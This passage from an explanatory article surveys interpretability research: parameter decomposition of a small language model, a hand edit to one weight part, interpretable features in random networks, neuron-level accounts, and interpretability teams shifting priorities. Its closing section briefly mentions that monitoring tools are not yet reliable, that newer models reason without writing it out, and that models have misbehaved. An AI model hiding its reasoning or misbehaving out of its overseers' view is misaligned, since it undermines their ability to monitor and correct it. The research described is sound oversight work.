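2. Any one input needs as few parts as possible.
3. One can remove the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

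For the second requirement, the researchers train another network to estimate each part's importance, g, for each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the whole part, and 0 means that it doesn't need the part at all. A penalty pushes these values towards 0. For the third, they replace the weights with

W′ = Σ m uvᵀ

where each part's multiplier m can be anything from its g to 1, and train the parts so that the model's predictions hardly change.

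The phrase "in any combination" excludes some bad splits. Suppose someone splits W into A, B, E and −E, where both rows of E are (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), removing both E and −E leaves the output at (4, 4), so neither seems necessary. But removing only −E changes the output to (6, 6), so the two can't both count as unneeded. The phrase also excludes a lookup table in which every training input has its own part, made to give the right output when all the others are off, because turning some of the others back on would ruin the output.

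Nobody can check every combination, so the researchers test two kinds. They remove random amounts of the unneeded parts, and they also use gradient ascent to search for the most damaging removals, which they call adversarial. Random removals can miss a problem. With one pair of E and −E, random removals shift each output by 2/3 on average, while the worst choice shifts it by 2. With 100 such pairs, they typically shift it by about 8, while the worst choice shifts it by 200.

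Being rank-one doesn't make a part simple enough, because two unrelated parts that write the same thing can merge:

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

The researchers therefore add a penalty of roughly N log₂(1 + N) for a part that N tokens need. The penalty is 25.4 for a merged part that eight tokens need, but 18.6 in total for two separate parts needed by four tokens each. Some parts still seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

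### From toy networks to a language model

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version of the method in 2025. Each part contained as many numbers as the whole network, so splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would take 280 billion numbers. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts each input would use, and the method estimated each part's importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide.

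*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced rank-one parts, random removal of parts, and trained estimates of each part's importance. A rank-one part of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes only 3,840 numbers to store. In tests on toy networks whose mechanisms were already known, the method recovered those mechanisms, including in two networks that were too difficult for the first version. This is good evidence that the method can find the right parts when they exist, although only in very small networks.

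The Goodfire study, published in April 2026, added adversarial removals and the penalty on how often a part is needed. It applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers left out the about 39 million parameters that convert tokens into activations and back, and split the other 24 matrices into up to 38,912 parts. After training, 9,972 parts were still in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average, or about 2%.

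### How well the parts reproduce the model

The table compares the original model with versions built from the parts. The penalty is the usual training penalty for language models, averaged over tokens, so lower is better. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same penalty as each version.

| Version of the model | Penalty | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
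| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed parts kept | 2.94 | 12% |

The penalties look similar, but when the model uses only the 205 parts needed per token, it predicts no better than the original did after 12% of its training. Those parts therefore leave out much of what the model learned after that point.

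The split also meets the third requirement only approximately. After a 20-step search for damaging removals, the probability that the altered model gave to the tokens the original expected was about 2.3 times lower, on a geometric average. After 320 steps, its predictions had almost nothing in common with the original's. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because a long search can add up tiny effects from parts that hardly matter in practice. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they think a much better result is possible.

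The researchers also compared the parts with transcoders that replaced all four feed-forward layers. With the same number of active pieces, the parts damaged the model's predictions less, under all three ways of counting the pieces. But the researchers had trained the parts to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer. When they trained both for the same goals, the parts no longer clearly did better overall, although they did do better on tests that differed from their training.

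The comparison across sizes favours parameter decomposition more clearly. Larger transcoders tend to split a broad feature into many narrow ones, and the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. When the researchers allowed parameter decomposition eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). This suggests that the number depends more on the model than on the size the researchers chose, though similar numbers don't prove that the parts were the same each time.

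The parts can also span more than one attention head. In the model's second layer, several heads attend to the previous token. The researchers traced much of this behaviour to one pair of parts that spans these heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads, while removing comparable parts changed little.

### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". The researchers used random and adversarial removals to search for the parts this prediction depends on, and found 150. They then estimated how strongly each part influences later ones and followed the two strongest routes.

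1. Parts in the first layer pick up from "princess" that the person is female. Attention in the last layer carries this to the position of "lost", where another part raises the score of "her". When the researchers removed that last part from the model, its top prediction changed to "his".
2. Parts in the third layer respond to "lost" as a verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

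When the researchers repeated the search without random or adversarial removals, they found only six parts, almost exactly those on the two routes. With just these parts, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model did. It also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But when the researchers restored other parts in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer, but they don't explain how the full model keeps other continuations from becoming more likely than "her". The same kind of test lowered the probability of "her" for the set of 150 to 0.443, so that set was incomplete too.

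For "The prince lost", the researchers found 160 parts, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions for the princess sentence. A six-part version for the prince sentence predicted "his" even when given the princess sentence, so the model may predict "his" by default and "her" only with specific information. A claim of shared knowledge needs this kind of evidence that the same weights contribute to both sentences, but two sentences are a very small sample.

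The influences in such a diagram apply only to one sentence, and nobody can compute the model's output from the diagram alone. The researchers therefore call their explanation incomplete, even for the cases they traced.

### Changing a part by hand

The researchers also tried to change what the model does by editing a single part. They found six parts in one matrix of the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced what it writes with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The new matrix is

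W′ = W − (u + αw)vᵀ

where w is a vector of length 1 in the direction for "o", and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because v · x is negative on emoticons, so the edit raises the score of "o".

The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. The researchers also trained small additions to the same matrix to produce the same behaviour. Training on 947 examples caused fewer side effects than the edit, while training on 10 caused fewer near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a task with conveniently specialised parts.

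Unlike the methods for editing facts, this edit started from a part whose normal role was already known. It also removed what the part previously wrote. But the other five parts for emoticons remained, so the model may have kept much of its old knowledge about emoticons.

### Readable parts in random networks

A short, sensible description of a part doesn't prove that the part corresponds to something the network learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. By the usual automated measures, the autoencoders' features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained transformers.

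One likely reason is that text is full of regularities. Random weights still turn similar inputs into similar activations, so a feature can respond to one word or a group of related words without any training. A score for how readable a feature is doesn't measure how abstract it is, so the trained networks may still have had more sophisticated features.

This matters for the Goodfire study because it used a similar test. The researchers showed a language model several texts that needed a certain part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The parts did about as well as features from ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, but scored much lower without that cut-off.

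The labels can also make a part look simpler than it is. One part that carries information about "princess" responds to female names and texts about women, but also to other texts, perhaps especially scientific ones. The automatic labels for two other parts don't show that these parts respond mainly near the start of a text.

The removals and the edit are better evidence than the labels because they are interventions. Decomposing a network with random weights in the same way would be a further control. If its inputs needed equally few parts, and those parts had equally good labels, then neither the small number of parts nor the quality of the labels would be evidence of learned knowledge.

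### Whether there is only one correct account

Networks with the same outputs can have different weights, and a single set of weights may also have several explanations. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in 2025 on networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, they found that more than one could match the same network.

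The requirement about removals rules out many false explanations, but more than one explanation can still meet it. Suppose two routes through a network each compute the right answer, and the output is the larger of their results. One could call the first route necessary and remove any amount of the second, or the reverse. Both descriptions meet the requirement and are equally short.

The Goodfire researchers also make a more basic assumption, that a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs. Otherwise no one could separate it into parts. They note that one also has to accept as a philosophical matter that such mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks. The small number of parts needed per token supports the assumption, but the network loses accuracy when only those parts are used, which counts against a clean separation. If a decomposition failed, it would be hard to tell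 whether the network had no separate mechanisms or the method had missed them.

### Neurons as the natural parts

Other researchers think neurons are already suitable parts to divide a network into. Many others had given up on studying single neurons because each seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that poor tools and correctable design problems caused much of this impression. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. Preliminary checks of a language model with 32 billion parameters led to an estimate that about 90% of cases have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of things is often detecting one concept that has grown. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to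 detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, find that neurons in feed-forward layers are sparse, predictable, and possible to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and raises the score of "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So the weights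 may hold a fact in readable form even if it has no single location.

Larger models may use a smaller share of their neurons for each token but more neurons in total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many of the most active neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in the penalty to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept was about twenty times as high. Even if each neuron were easy to describe, a full account of one prediction would be much longer for the largest model.

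Neurons have the advantage of already being in the network, so a researcher can't create them by choosing a penalty. But they don't divide up the attention matrices, which the Goodfire method can split, and many neurons in Othello-GPT had no simple description. Both approaches may describe the same computation accurately in different terms. If so, readable parts can exist even if no one finds a single correct list of them.

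### How difficult a complete account has proved

None of these methods has yet produced a complete account of a large language model. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing one by splitting networks into parts that people could understand and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted to work likely to help with AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is more tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

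Difficulty was only one reason for the change. Lindsey also says that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more of what the models are doing. The team also has to investigate cases where models have misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and co-authors, describes a similar move that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct practical use. These decisions are evidence that a complete account would take more time and effort than the teams think they can spare, but they don't show that the weights lack parts people could understand.
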